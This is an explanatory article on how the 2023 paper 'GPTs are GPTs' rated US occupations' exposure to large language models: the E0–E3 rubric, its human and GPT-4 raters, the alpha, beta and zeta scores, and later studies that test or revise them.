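# The exposure rubric and annotation methods of "GPTs are GPTs" (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock)

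## What the paper measured and the job data it used

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023) studies how much of the work done in the United States large language models could speed up. A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and can read and write text and code. The authors had in mind OpenAI's models of early 2023, especially GPT-4. Tyna Eloundou, Pamela Mishkin and Sam Manning worked at OpenAI, the company whose models they were assessing. Manning also worked at the research organisation OpenResearch, and Daniel Rock worked at the University of Pennsylvania.

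The title plays on two meanings of "GPT". It stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and for general-purpose technology, the economists' term for technologies like the steam engine or the computer that spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. "GPTs are GPTs" examines whether LLMs fit that description, and in particular whether they are pervasive. It therefore estimates how many kinds of work an LLM could affect at all, and does not try to predict how many jobs would disappear.

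*GPTs are GPTs* exists in three versions. OpenAI published the first on 17 March 2023. After three revisions that month, the authors posted a fuller version on 21 August, which most later studies cite. The abstract on OpenAI's page uses the term "GPTs". In the August abstract, the authors refer instead to LLMs, distinguish the models from software that might be built on them, and say they are not predicting how fast either will develop or spread. The journal *Science* published the work in June 2024 as *GPTs are GPTs: Labor market impact potential of LLMs*, dropping "an early look" from the title. The headline figure also changed, from about 19% of workers with at least half their tasks affected to just over 46% of jobs with more than half affected, but the authors counted the effect of added software differently in the two figures.

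### Exposure, not job loss

The quantity that all three versions report is "exposure". A task is exposed if access to an LLM, or to software built on one, could cut the time a worker needs for it by at least half, with no loss of quality. Rock gave the short form on a Wharton radio programme, as Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported: could an LLM "cut the time it takes to do a task in half"? (The labels E0 to E3 record whether it could, and by what route.)

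Under this definition, writing a report is not exposed if an LLM cuts the time it takes from four hours to two and a half, even though the worker saves more than a third of the time. Writing a better report in the same four hours does not count either. The authors call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it because raters find "half the time" easy to picture, and because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimated ones and so preferred a high bar.

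Exposure also doesn't show whether a worker will gain or lose work. A translator who takes on twice as many commissions has the same exposure as one who loses half of them. Predicting which will happen requires information about adoption and demand, which a list of tasks doesn't contain. On adoption, the authors give the example of law, where a model's usefulness depends on whether lawyers can trust its output without going back to the original documents. On demand, Rock told the radio programme, "I don't think job losses should be our operating model", and said that higher productivity will expand the volume of work in some fields, while in others there may not be enough extra work.

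Eloundou and colleagues did not offer their exposure scores as a forecast of job losses, and an earlier case supports that caution. Economists had used much the same method to estimate how many US jobs firms could move abroad, and one prominent attempt put the share at roughly a quarter. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth, according to a March 2026 study of AI and the labour market by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic also compared the exposure scores with the US government's projections of job growth to 2034 and found no correlation, which would be a poor result if the scores were meant to forecast job losses.

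### From a rubric for machine learning to a rubric for LLMs

"GPTs are GPTs" rates the exposure of each task in an occupation separately, then combines the ratings into a score for the occupation. Economists call this the task approach and usually trace it to a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who treated an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some better suited to a given technology than others. In Anthropic's example of a teacher, AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom.

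The closest forerunner of the 2023 study applied this approach to machine learning. For *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock had crowd workers rate 2,069 work activities using a rubric of 23 statements, each scored on a five-point scale of agreement. One criterion was whether people can measure the actions and outputs in a task well enough for a machine to learn the link between them. The researchers turned the ratings into a measure called "suitability for machine learning" and extended it to tasks and occupations. They stated that the rubric covers only technical feasibility, not the economic, legal and cultural side of adoption, and that it needs updating as the technology changes.

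Their results are also the best argument for rating tasks rather than whole occupations. Scores varied almost three times as much across tasks (standard deviation 0.31) as across occupations (0.11), because most jobs mix suitable and unsuitable tasks, and the differences average out. Few if any occupations consisted wholly of suitable tasks. A rater who gave each occupation a single label would miss most of the variation between tasks.

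Eloundou and colleagues say their method builds primarily on the 2018 one, and Rock is an author of both papers. They replaced the 23 statements with one question about time saved, asked it about LLMs, and applied it to tasks within occupations as well as to shared activities. The two measures agree only loosely. With salaries and several other earlier measures held fixed, an extra point of suitability for machine learning goes with an exposure score about 0.3 higher when GPT-4 did the labelling, and about 0.2 higher when people did. But occupations differ little in suitability, so a typical difference between two of them corresponds to a difference in exposure of about 0.05 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some occupations rank very differently on the two measures. Animal scientists had the second-lowest suitability score in 2018, but in 2023 human raters put them among the five most exposed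 occupations. The measures differ presumably partly because the 2018 researchers were considering image recognition, speech recognition and prediction, whereas LLMs draft text.

### Tasks and work activities in O*NET

Both studies took their job data from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes occupations and draws on surveys of workers about what they do. Eloundou and colleagues used release 27.2, with 1,016 occupations, 19,265 tasks and 2,087 "detailed work activities" (DWAs).

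Each task in O*NET belongs to one occupation. A DWA is a more general description that tasks in several occupations can share, and a task may have one DWA, several or none. There are about nine tasks for every DWA, so a rater who labels DWAs instead of tasks has far fewer items to label.

Labelling a DWA without knowing the occupation is imprecise, as an example from the paper shows. Gambling cage workers, who handle money in casinos, and online merchants share the DWA "Execute sales or other financial transactions". The cage worker does this in person, cashing cheques for patrons, while the online merchant does it entirely on a computer. An LLM could plausibly speed up the merchant's work but can do little to help the cage worker, yet a rater who sees only the DWA must give both the same label. The human raters mostly did not know which occupations were associated with the DWAs they labelled.

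O*NET gives each task a relevance rating, which is the share of surveyed workers who say the task is part of their job. Up to and including the 28-series releases, a task needed a rating of only 10% to stay on the list, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. The lists in release 27.2 can therefore include tasks that nine in ten people in the occupation never do. O*NET raised the minimum to 25% from release 29.0. Excluding 80 occupations that were due for new ratings anyway, the change affected 466 task statements, or about one in forty, so it probably makes a large difference to few occupations.

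A replication should use O*NET release 27.2, not the current release. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, count 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs in release 30.2. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the study covered 21,000 tasks, which looks like the sum of the tasks and the detailed work activities (DWAs).

### The objection to breaking jobs into tasks

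"GPTs are GPTs" raises the most serious doubt about its own approach, which is that it is unclear how far occupations break down into tasks at all. A task list may leave out unwritten skills that a competent worker needs. One task may have to be finished before another can start. A single task may also contain sub-tasks, some much easier to automate than others. The paper concedes that if the breakdown misrepresents how people do most of the work in an occupation, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated".

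Sub-tasks are the easiest of these to deal with. The 50% threshold already partly accounts for them, because speeding up a fifth of a task cannot halve the time the whole task takes. Mouchel and colleagues account for them explicitly by keeping O*NET's tasks but requiring each model that rates them to split a task into two to five sub-tasks and label the whole task by whichever part takes the most time.

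Dependence between tasks is harder to handle because it affects the sum of the labels rather than any single label. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can take over unbroken runs. Suppose two jobs have six steps each, three of them exposed. In one job the exposed steps come first; in the other, exposed and unexposed steps alternate. Both jobs are 50% exposed, but only the first has a run of three steps that AI could take over. A firm may even give AI a step that people do better if it lies in the middle of a run. Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in existing patterns of automation, where AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

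Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a related conclusion about jobs in which one poorly done task spoils the whole product. When a machine takes over some of a job's tasks, the worker can concentrate on the rest, which become more valuable, and pay can rise. Indices that average over tasks will then overstate displacement. This is a strong objection to reading exposure as a forecast of lost jobs, but a much weaker one to the claim that LLMs could speed up a certain share of tasks.

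In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the omission of unwritten skill. They work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and argue that a list of tasks captures "what can be itemized" but misses the judgement, trust and relationships that hold a job together. They cite a 2026 replication by Yin and colleagues, who gave the original rubric to three newer models. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about occupations that mix mental with physical work, where Lund and colleagues would expect a task list to fail. The pattern fits their argument, but it could also arise because tasks that mix desk work and handwork often lie close to the rubric's threshold of a 50% time saving, and raters will split over close calls whether or not the list is complete. Lund and colleagues also describe the original question as whether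 GPT-4 can "perform economically valuable tasks". That is looser than what Eloundou and colleagues asked, since a tool can halve the time a task takes without being able to perform it alone.

### A US list of jobs

O*NET describes American work, and Eloundou and colleagues name their focus on the United States as the main limit on applying the results elsewhere. This doesn't weaken their own claims, which concern US workers, but it becomes a problem when other researchers apply the scores to other countries.

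Lund and colleagues give two examples. Humlum and Vestergaard, who studied chatbot use in Denmark, had to map the US classification of occupations to the international one and could keep only the occupations that matched cleanly. Serôdio, writing on the United Kingdom, had to assume that US and British job titles refer to the same work. O*NET also has no separate category for data workers, who prepare the material used to train AI systems. Many of these workers are in poorer countries.

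Two studies suggest how much this matters. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of the work that people could hand to AI agents, uses a conversion table that applies the US mix of tasks unchanged to every country. The slope of its comparison between countries is 7.23 with O*NET tasks, 6.92 when ESCO, a European bank of skills, replaces O*NET for farm work alone, and 4.66 when ESCO replaces it for all work. Replacing O*NET entirely therefore shrinks the gap between countries by more than a third but does not eliminate it. In the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which scores tasks separately for 124 countries, local conditions change which occupations are most exposed. The scores adjusted for each country also help predict firms' use of technology in countries left out of the estimation.

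### What supports the task approach

The critics' own methods lend this approach some support. Mouchel and colleagues still use the O*NET task as their unit. Lund and colleagues survey four families of newer measures and report that none discards exposure scoring. They want to use it as a starting point and add information about workflow and workers.

Data on how people use LLMs also support the labels on single tasks. Anthropic sorted conversations with its model Claude into O*NET tasks and compared them with the 2023 labels. The study had rated about 97% of the observed tasks as exposed, either to an LLM alone or to one with added software. GPT-4 had given those labels to only 56% of all tasks, so the share is far higher than it would be if use were spread evenly across tasks. The data cover only users of one company's model. They also cannot show that a job is the sum of its tasks, because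 Anthropic had to divide the work into O*NET tasks before counting it.

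## How each task was labelled, and by whom

Raters in the 2023 study labelled each task by imagining a worker with access to an LLM and judging how much faster the work would go. The appendix to *GPTs are GPTs* contains the full rubric, whose wording differs between the March and August 2023 versions. The account below starts with the August version because it includes worked examples.

### The assumptions and the four tests

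The imagined worker has average expertise in the job and a laptop with common accessories, such as a microphone. The worker also has any software or computer hardware that the task description mentions, but no other physical tools or materials. These assumptions are enough to decide the label for many tasks. For example, one O*NET task for acute care nurses is to set up, operate or monitor ventilators, catheters and similar equipment, and a laptop with an LLM does little to speed that up.

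The imagined LLM is OpenAI's most powerful. It takes up to 2,000 words of text as input, produces text as output, and has no access to facts from the past year unless the worker supplies them. It is less clear which model this meant in practice, because the worker reaches the LLM through an interface like ChatGPT, which still offered only GPT-3.5 models, not GPT-4, when the labelling took place.

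An example that is not from the paper shows how the tests work. An office worker has to summarise a report for a manager.

A task is labelled E1 (direct exposure) if the LLM alone could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. The rubric's examples include writing and editing text or code, translating, answering questions about a document, and summarising medium-length documents. Summarising a 1,500-word report would therefore be E1.

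The label E2 covers tasks that the LLM alone may not speed up enough, but for which "it is easy to imagine" added software that would halve the time. A task involving a 100-page report could fall under E2, because the LLM cannot take in a document that long. Such software might summarise documents of more than 2,000 words, fetch recent facts from the internet or search an organisation's own files. The rubric's examples include a tool that suggests live replies to customer service agents and one that gives each student essay a letter grade.

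E3 is for tasks that need images as well as text. The worker also has a system that can view, caption and create still images, but it cannot take video or read precise measurements from a picture. If the report exists only as a scan, the task is E3. The wording of this test is looser because it requires "a significant reduction" in time and doesn't mention half. The analysis counts E3 as E2, so a rater who read the phrase literally could have added tasks to E2 for which the tools save less than half the time.

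Tasks that fit no other label are E0, no exposure. The August text defines E0 tasks as those for which direct access to the LLM cannot cut the time needed by half or more. That definition also fits every E2 task, so a rater has to rule out E2 and E3 before choosing E0. Another rule assigns E0 to tasks that need a high degree of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations. If the office worker must present the report face to face and take questions, the task is probably E0.

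The short summary of the rubric in the body of the paper defines E0 as "no or minimal reduction" in time, which leaves a task with a 30% time saving without a label. That task is E0 under the full rubric, which anyone repeating the study should use.

### Why the threshold is half

Eloundou and colleagues set the threshold at half partly because half is easy to picture and real savings would probably be smaller than estimated ones. They also expected firms to adopt LLMs soonest and most widely where the productivity gain was considerable, and a high threshold picks out those uses.

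When Eloundou et al. labelled tasks themselves, they found that the 50% time-saving threshold corresponded closely to whether an LLM, or software built on one, could do the core of the task or nearly all of it. A rater who finds it hard to estimate the time saved can instead ask the easier question of whether the model could do most of the task. The two questions have the same answer for many tasks, but the easier one will overstate exposure where checking the model's output takes as long as doing the work.

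Any single threshold also treats tasks that fall just short of it the same as tasks that fall far short. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, keep the 50% line in their own rubric but call the four classes coarse because they force each borderline task into a single class. They suggest that later work use continuous measures, with separate scores for how much AI speeds up a task directly, how much the gain depends on added software, and how large the risk to quality is.

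### The worked examples

The August text includes five examples with labels and explanations. In the clearest one, inspectors and testers adjust, clean or repair products and equipment to correct defects. The task is labelled E0 because more than half of it requires hands. Raters are therefore supposed to weigh the physical part of a task against the rest, and a task that involves a little handwork can still count as exposed.

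The E1 example is computer scientists applying theory to create new technology. The explanation is that the model can learn the theory in training and the worker can put the principles to be adapted into the input. Even if both are true, they don't show that the work would take half as long, because a model could know a field's theory and still save a researcher little time in inventing something with it. The example encourages raters to label tasks by what the model knows, which is a more generous test than the one in the definition.

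The other three examples are all E2, for different reasons. The first is booking a table at a restaurant. According to the explanation, services such as Resy already automate this and it is unclear what an LLM would add, but someone could build a tool that lets people ask an LLM to book through Resy. The explanation includes no claim that this would halve the time. The second is negotiating purchases or contracts. Each party could write down its point of view and let an LLM resolve the dispute, but many people would first have to accept the new tools. A rater could equally have applied the rule on human interaction and chosen E0.

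The third is an allergist prescribing medication. The explanation is that the model can suggest diagnoses and write prescriptions and case notes, but a human must use judgement to make the final decision. There is no mention of added software. By the definitions, the task should be E1 if the drafting saves half the doctor's time and E0 if nothing could save that much. E2 serves instead as a middle label for work in which an LLM helps but a person has to decide.

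If raters followed the examples, the E2 labels mix two kinds of task, and readers can't tell them apart from the published labels alone. For tasks involving long documents or company files, better tools would remove the obstacle. For prescribing, the obstacle is the need for a doctor's decision, and no amount of software development will move the task to E1. The *Science* article describes E2 tasks as exposed once somebody builds the software, which fits only the first kind.

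The explanations for the restaurant and negotiation examples also contain the tag "(E3)", although both are labelled E2 and neither involves images. The tag is probably left over from a draft that numbered the classes differently.

### The stricter text of March 2023

The March text has the same four classes but adds strict rules for E0 that the August text lacks. A task that involves any use of a hand is E0. Raters should not count the LLM, or tools built on it, as able to perform acts that the law reserves for humans. Raters who are in doubt should choose E0.

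The first rule changes the label of many mixed tasks. Suppose a clerk spends an hour drafting a letter and two minutes printing and posting it. Under the August text, this task is E1 because the LLM speeds up nearly all of the work, but under the March text it is E0 because posting a letter requires using a hand. Read literally, the rule would also cover typing, so each rater has to decide which uses of a hand count.

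The prescribing task shows the effect of the other two rules. It is E2 under the August text. Under the March text, a rater would note that the law lets only licensed professionals prescribe, and would choose E0. Software could arguably still save the doctor half the time, since the law governs the decision and the signature, not the drafting of notes. But a rater who sees both sides would be in doubt, and the rule for doubtful cases also gives E0. The same reasoning applies to other licensed work, such as signing off an audit. A study that applies the March text will therefore tend to find less exposure in the professions than one that applies the August text, even with the same raters and tasks.

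Eloundou and colleagues write that they gave the human raters and GPT-4 slightly different wordings of the rubric, to steer the model towards reasonable labels without influencing the humans too much. GPT-4 received two wordings, Rubric 1 and Rubric 2, and the main GPT-4 results come from Rubric 1. Neither appendix identifies its text as the human version, Rubric 1 or Rubric 2, so it is unclear which text produced the published labels. A replication should state which printed text it uses and should not present that text as the source of the human or the GPT-4 labels.

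### The human raters

The authors assigned the human labels for those of O*NET's detailed work activities (DWAs) that clearly required physical effort or manual dexterity. Contractors labelled the remaining DWAs and a subset of the tasks, including tasks with no DWA attached and tasks for which the DWA labels gave no clear answer. For most other tasks, the human label is therefore inferred from the label on a broader DWA.

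The contractors had reviewed GPT outputs extensively for OpenAI's alignment work, which trained models to follow people's instructions. They knew what the models did well and badly, which few people did in early 2023, months after ChatGPT's release. But they did not come from a wide range of occupations. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias judgements about how reliable an LLM would be in unfamiliar jobs, and say that good labels need people who do the work or know it in depth. In the *Science* article, they add that raters without such experience have a limited understanding of an occupation's workflows and software (page reproduced in Autor and Thompson's 2024 lecture slides, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*).

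This weakness should affect E2 more than E1, because applying E1 mainly requires knowing what an LLM can do with text, while applying E2 requires knowing what software people in the occupation already have and what a better tool would change. Consistent with this, human raters and GPT-4 both gave E1 to about 14% of the tasks in an average occupation, but human raters gave E2 to 32% and GPT-4 to 41%. The gap could also mean that GPT-4 was too quick to label tasks as ones that software could help with, so it does not show whether the human raters or GPT-4 understood the jobs better.

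Recruiting workers from each occupation would have caused a different problem, because most of them had little or no experience with LLMs at the time. Choosing raters who knew the models was defensible for a first estimate. The same choice would be harder to defend in a new study, because researchers can now find people in many occupations who use LLMs at work.

### GPT-4 as a rater

An early version of GPT-4 labelled every task from its description and occupation, information that the human raters mostly lacked. When a person and GPT-4 labelled the same task differently, the cause may have been different assessments of what an LLM can do, or the person may have been labelling a vaguer description. For online merchants, for example, GPT-4 was given "Deliver e-mail confirmation of completed transactions and shipment", not the DWA they share with gambling cage workers.

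The authors adjusted the prompt before using it by trying out wordings on a small sample, comparing GPT-4's labels with human ones (their own, according to the March version), and editing the rubric to bring the two closer. They report that the labels were sensitive to the prompt's wording, order and level of detail, to the definitions of key terms, and to whether the rubric included particular examples. In the *Science* article, as Autor and Thompson reproduce it, the authors call the method fragile unless there is another set of labels to validate it against.

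The GPT-4 labels also influenced the human ones. Eloundou and colleagues tried several methods of combining the DWA labels, found that none made much difference to agreement with GPT-4, and finally collected additional labels for tasks with significant disagreement. This was a sensible use of a limited budget, since those tasks were the most likely to be mislabelled. However, the human and GPT-4 labels are not independent, because the researchers tuned the prompt towards human judgement and then revisited human judgements where the two conflicted. Both steps tend to raise the agreement rate without showing that the shared answer is right. The researchers write that none of their sources of labels is the definitive truth, though they treat the human labels as their primary results.

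"GPTs are GPTs" used labels from both people and GPT-4. Mouchel and colleagues criticise the 2023 framework for classifying tasks with a single proprietary model and no outside evidence. This fairly describes the GPT-4 labels, which many later studies reuse, but it omits the human labels.

### A separate rating for automation

Eloundou and colleagues tried to separate exposure from automation in what they call an exploratory analysis. They gave GPT-4 a second rubric for rating how much of a task an LLM-based system could complete on its own, with high quality and reliability. The rubric has five levels, ranging from tasks where the system cannot reliably do any part alone to full automation, where it needs no human intervention. Autor and Thompson reproduce the page from *Science* that describes this attempt, but under the heading "Economists also equate 'exposure' with job loss".

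GPT-4 rated only 1.86% of tasks as fully automatable by a language model, even with added software, but rated more than 71% as having at least some component that such a system could plausibly complete. This gap is a good reason not to equate exposure with replacement.

The two ratings are still closely related. The automation scores explain 55.6% of the variation in exposure between tasks, and the authors conclude that occupations at greater risk of automation may also gain more from LLMs as an aid. This evidence is weaker than the exposure labels because no human raters checked the automation scores. Where GPT-4 supplied both ratings, its bias may also explain part of the relationship, because a model that overestimates LLMs on one rubric will probably overestimate them on the other.

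### The classes redefined for AI agents

Several of the rubric's assumptions are now out of date. The limits of 2,000 words and year-old knowledge no longer hold, and current systems can browse the web, use other software and carry out multi-step plans. The assumption about images was already becoming outdated in 2023. The authors note that GPT-4 could process images, but they left vision out of direct exposure.

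Mouchel and colleagues kept the four labels and the 50% threshold so that readers could compare their results with those from 2023, but rewrote the definitions for a 2026 AI agent.

| Label | August 2023 text | Mouchel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The LLM cannot halve the time, or the task needs a high degree of human interaction | The agent cannot halve the time; or over half the work is physical or in person; or the main obstacle is physical access, a sign-off in person or live interaction |
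| E1 | The LLM alone halves the time, with text in and text out | The agent halves the time using an ordinary browser and office software |
| E2 | Added software halves the time, for example by handling long documents, recent facts or company files | Deeper integration halves the time, for example with proprietary systems, internal databases or compliance rules |
| E3 | Still images are needed; no video | Images or video are needed, and visual understanding is the main obstacle |

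Under the new text, summarising the 100-page report moves from E2 to E1. Booking a restaurant most likely does too, since E1 now includes routine administration in a browser. Prescribing probably stays in E2, because work under compliance constraints belongs there and a legal requirement is now grounds for E0 only if someone must sign off in person, a narrower rule than that of March 2023. For handwork, the new text uses the "more than half" threshold from the August inspector example instead of the March ban on any use of a hand.

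The labelling procedure changed too. Three models with publicly available weights labelled each task using relevant news articles and research abstracts found by a search, along with O*NET survey data on working conditions. They assigned fewer E2 and E3 labels than GPT-4 did in 2023, as one would expect once agents can do alone what used to require added software. They also assigned considerably more E0 labels, which is surprising after three years of progress. Mouchel and colleagues attribute this to the evidence, which they say makes the models more cautious about borderline tasks. They also ran a comparison that counts against another possible cause, the broader definition of E0. When one of the models used the new rubric without the evidence, its industry scores were often as high as those of 2023, and in some industries higher.

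## How labels became occupation scores

Eloundou and colleagues combined the task labels into three scores for each occupation, called alpha, beta and zeta. The three differ only in how much they count E2 tasks, which need added software and here include E3. With equal weight on every task, the formulas are:

- alpha = share of tasks labelled E1
- beta = share labelled E1 + 0.5 × share labelled E2
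- zeta = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

"GPTs are GPTs" presents alpha as a lower bound on exposure, covering what an LLM can speed up through a plain chat window. It presents zeta as an upper bound, reached if somebody builds all the software that the raters found easy to imagine. These bounds account only for uncertainty about added software, so exposure can fall outside them if the raters mislabelled tasks or if the models improve.

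Beta lies between them, and "GPTs are GPTs" uses it unless it names another score. Beta gives E2 tasks half weight because firms have to invest in tools before those tasks get faster. Eloundou et al. chose this weight rather than estimating it, since they had no data on what the software would cost or how much of it firms would build. The same reasoning would support a weight of a quarter or three quarters. With the human labels, those weights would put the average occupation at 0.22 or 0.38 instead of 0.30.

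Beta is the midpoint of alpha and zeta, so it adds no information to the other two, and on its own it doesn't show how far apart they are. An occupation scores 0.5 on beta if half its tasks are E1 and the rest E0, in which case workers could save time at once. It also scores 0.5 if every task is E2, in which case they would have to wait for software.

In later work, many researchers call zeta "gamma", its name in the public data file. *Global Automation Atlas* does this too. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, takes its scores from the file's alpha, beta and gamma columns. The "dv_rating" prefix on those columns marks GPT-4's labels. Researchers now often use "beta" for the value of a single task (1, 0.5 or 0) as well as for an occupation's average.

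### A worked example

An event coordinator, an occupation invented for this example, has five tasks. O*NET divides an occupation's tasks into core and supplemental ones, and some of the paper's calculations give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.

| Task | Type | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Write invitations | Core | E1 |
| Answer questions from the organisation's booking records | Core | E2 |
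| Set up the hall | Core | E0 |
| Summarise long supplier contracts | Supplemental | E2 |
| Greet guests at the door | Supplemental | E0 |

With equal weights, alpha is 1/5 = 0.20, beta is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.40, and zeta is 3/5 = 0.60.

When core tasks count double, the weights add up to 8. Alpha is 2/8 = 0.25, beta is (2 + 1 + 0.5)/8 = 0.44, and zeta is (2 + 2 + 1)/8 = 0.63. The scores rise because the coordinator's core tasks are more exposed than the supplemental ones.

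Eloundou and colleagues used the double weight to compare their scores with earlier measures, and equal weights for their lists of the most exposed occupations and their tables by education and training. They report that the choice makes no meaningful difference. Weighting also makes little difference in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which builds another index from O*NET tasks. Its occupation averages with and without weights for task importance correlate at 0.9995. Changing the weights can still move an occupation across a nearby cut-off, so a replication should state its weights.

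### Average scores and the headline figures

The average occupation scored as follows.

| Score | Human labels | GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Beta | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Zeta | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Occupations vary widely around these averages. Mean beta from the human labels is 0.06 for jobs that need almost no preparation, such as dishwashing, and 0.47 for jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree. It falls slightly, to 0.43, for jobs that need more preparation than that.

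"GPTs are GPTs" uses the gap between alpha and zeta as evidence that LLMs will lead to further inventions, noting that added software accounts for more than twice as much exposure as LLMs alone. But that gap consists entirely of E2 labels, which record software that raters could imagine. It shows that people who knew the models saw many openings for new tools in 2023, which is weaker evidence than a count of existing tools.

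The study's best-known figures are that about 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. Both figures use beta, which counts an E2 task as half an E1 task, so an occupation reaches 0.10 if a tenth of its tasks are E1 or a fifth are E2. The event coordinator has three exposed tasks out of five but a beta of 0.40 (0.44 if core tasks count double), so event coordinators would not be among the 19%. The main text of the March version describes the 80% instead as workers in an occupation with "at least one task exposed", which is an easier threshold to meet for any occupation with more than ten tasks.

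The share above one half depends far more on the choice of score than on anything else.

| Version | What is counted | Alpha above half | Beta above half | Zeta above half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Workers | 2.4% | 18.6% | 49.6% |
| August 2023 | Occupations | 2.3% | 21.6% | 47.3% |
| *Science*, 2024 | Jobs | 1.8% | – | just over 46% |

The abstract of the *Science* article gives only the lowest and highest estimates. Its 46% corresponds to the 49.6% of March 2023, not to the 19%, which uses beta. Counting workers instead of occupations gives large occupations more influence, but it changes the results little because exposure is almost unrelated to an occupation's size. The employment data mostly leave out self-employed and undocumented workers.

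In the March version, Eloundou and colleagues advise treating the scores as relative, so that an occupation at 0.6 counts as much more exposed than one at 0.1 but the exact values mean little. This advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with headline figures that depend on which side of 0.5 an occupation falls.

### Comparison with earlier measures

To check the scores, "GPTs are GPTs" regresses beta on eight earlier measures of exposure to AI, software, robots or automation, with and without average salary, for about 680 occupations. In the August table, the share of variation in beta that the earlier measures together explain (the R²) is highest for the human labels (0.71) and lowest for GPT-4's labels under the second wording of the rubric (0.60). The text beside the table gives a range of 60.7% to 72.8%, but the table's highest value is 71.2%.

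Most of the agreement seems to come from the divide between manual and desk work. One of the eight measures uses patent text to rate how far robots could do a job. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of that measure, with the other measures held fixed, lowers the human-labelled beta by about 0.17. The same move on the matching software measure raises it by only about 0.05. Jobs with a lot of routine manual work also score lower.

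The regression shows that the new scores sort occupations broadly as earlier measures do. A large mismatch would have been a warning sign. The regression can't show that LLMs would halve the time a task takes, because the earlier measures are also predictions. Scores that only separated office jobs from construction jobs would probably have done fairly well on the same test. "GPTs are GPTs" attributes part of the unexplained 28% to 40% of the variation to things earlier researchers could not have known about LLMs. Some of it could equally be labelling error, and the regression does not separate the two.

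### Combining beta with records of use

A stronger check compares the scores with what people do. A March 2026 Anthropic study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combines beta with records of Claude conversations to produce a measure called "observed exposure".

Steele and Cruz (2026) restate the formula in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. A task scores 0 if its beta is below 0.5, which is true of about 44% of tasks, or if it accounts for less than 0.0025% of Claude traffic (about 100 queries). Any other task scores 0.5 + 0.5 × the share of its use that is automated, meaning that Claude does the task instead of helping a person do it. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the estimated time workers spend on each task.

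Suppose people often use Claude to write invitations, 40% of this use is automated, and the coordinator's other tasks rarely appear in the traffic. Writing invitations then scores 0.70. If all five tasks take equal time, the coordinator's observed exposure is 0.14, compared with a beta of 0.40. The mean observed exposure across all occupations is 0.08.

This formula uses beta only as a filter. E1 and E2 tasks both pass it and then count the same, so E2's half weight disappears. Something similar seems to have happened in the study's most quoted comparison, in which LLMs could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations while Claude covers 33%. Anthropic presents the 94% as beta, but it is more likely zeta, the share of tasks labelled either E1 or E2. An average beta of 0.94 would require at least 88% of those tasks to be E1, and very few occupations in the whole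 economy reach that level under GPT-4's labels. If the 94% is zeta, the gap between it and 33% includes tasks that depend on software that may not exist.

Another reason for the gap, according to Massenkoff and McCrory, is that people don't use AI for every task it could do. GPT-4 labelled "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as E1, but they never saw Claude perform it. They think the label is right and that legal limits, software requirements or the need for human checks can keep use low.

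Unlike beta alone, observed exposure is slightly related to official projections of job growth. For each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth is 0.6 points lower. This is modest support for the measure, because the projections are also forecasts.

### Testing the scores against surveyed use

Records from a chat service cover only its users. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers directly by adding questions to a national online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. The survey ran in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, with 13,920 employed respondents. It identified each worker's occupation and listed the ten most important work activities for that occupation from O*NET. Workers ticked the activities they performed, then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. By May 2026, 45% of workers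 used generative AI in their jobs.

The researchers then tested how well GPT-4's version of the 2023 scores predicts the share of workers using AI. The table gives the R² for each score, with tasks grouped into broader activities.

| Score | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| Beta | 0.402 | 0.338 |
| Zeta | 0.496 | 0.439 |

Zeta thus explains about half the variation between occupations, a respectable result for labels made before most of these workers had used an LLM. A 2021 measure by Felten and colleagues, which links AI capabilities to the abilities a job needs, explains slightly more (0.529), even though it predates ChatGPT and zeta's rubric was designed around LLMs. Alpha is almost useless for explaining this variation.

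Zeta predicts use better than beta, which suggests that an E2 task should count for more than half when predicting who uses AI in 2025 and 2026. Claude's traffic suggests it should count for less than half. Tasks that GPT-4 labelled E1 make up 14% of all tasks but 68% of observed use, while E2 tasks make up 42% of tasks and about 29% of use, so an E2 task gets roughly a seventh as much use as an E1 task. The two results are compatible because the survey records whether a worker uses AI for a task at all, while traffic records how often, and coding makes up much of Claude's traffic. The right weight depends on what a researcher wants to predict, so studies that use beta should also report alpha and zeta.

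The largest errors include occupations whose workers used AI far less than zeta predicted, such as receptionists, medical secretaries, bank tellers and customer service representatives. Bick and colleagues would have expected 54% of receptionists to use AI, but only 7.6% did. They suggest that confidentiality and compliance rules, fixed workflows and limited technical skills limit AI use in these jobs. There is a similar gap for prescribing medical treatments, a task for which 4.9% of workers used AI against a predicted 25.5%. This would be expected if the obstacle is a doctor's responsibility rather than a lack of software.

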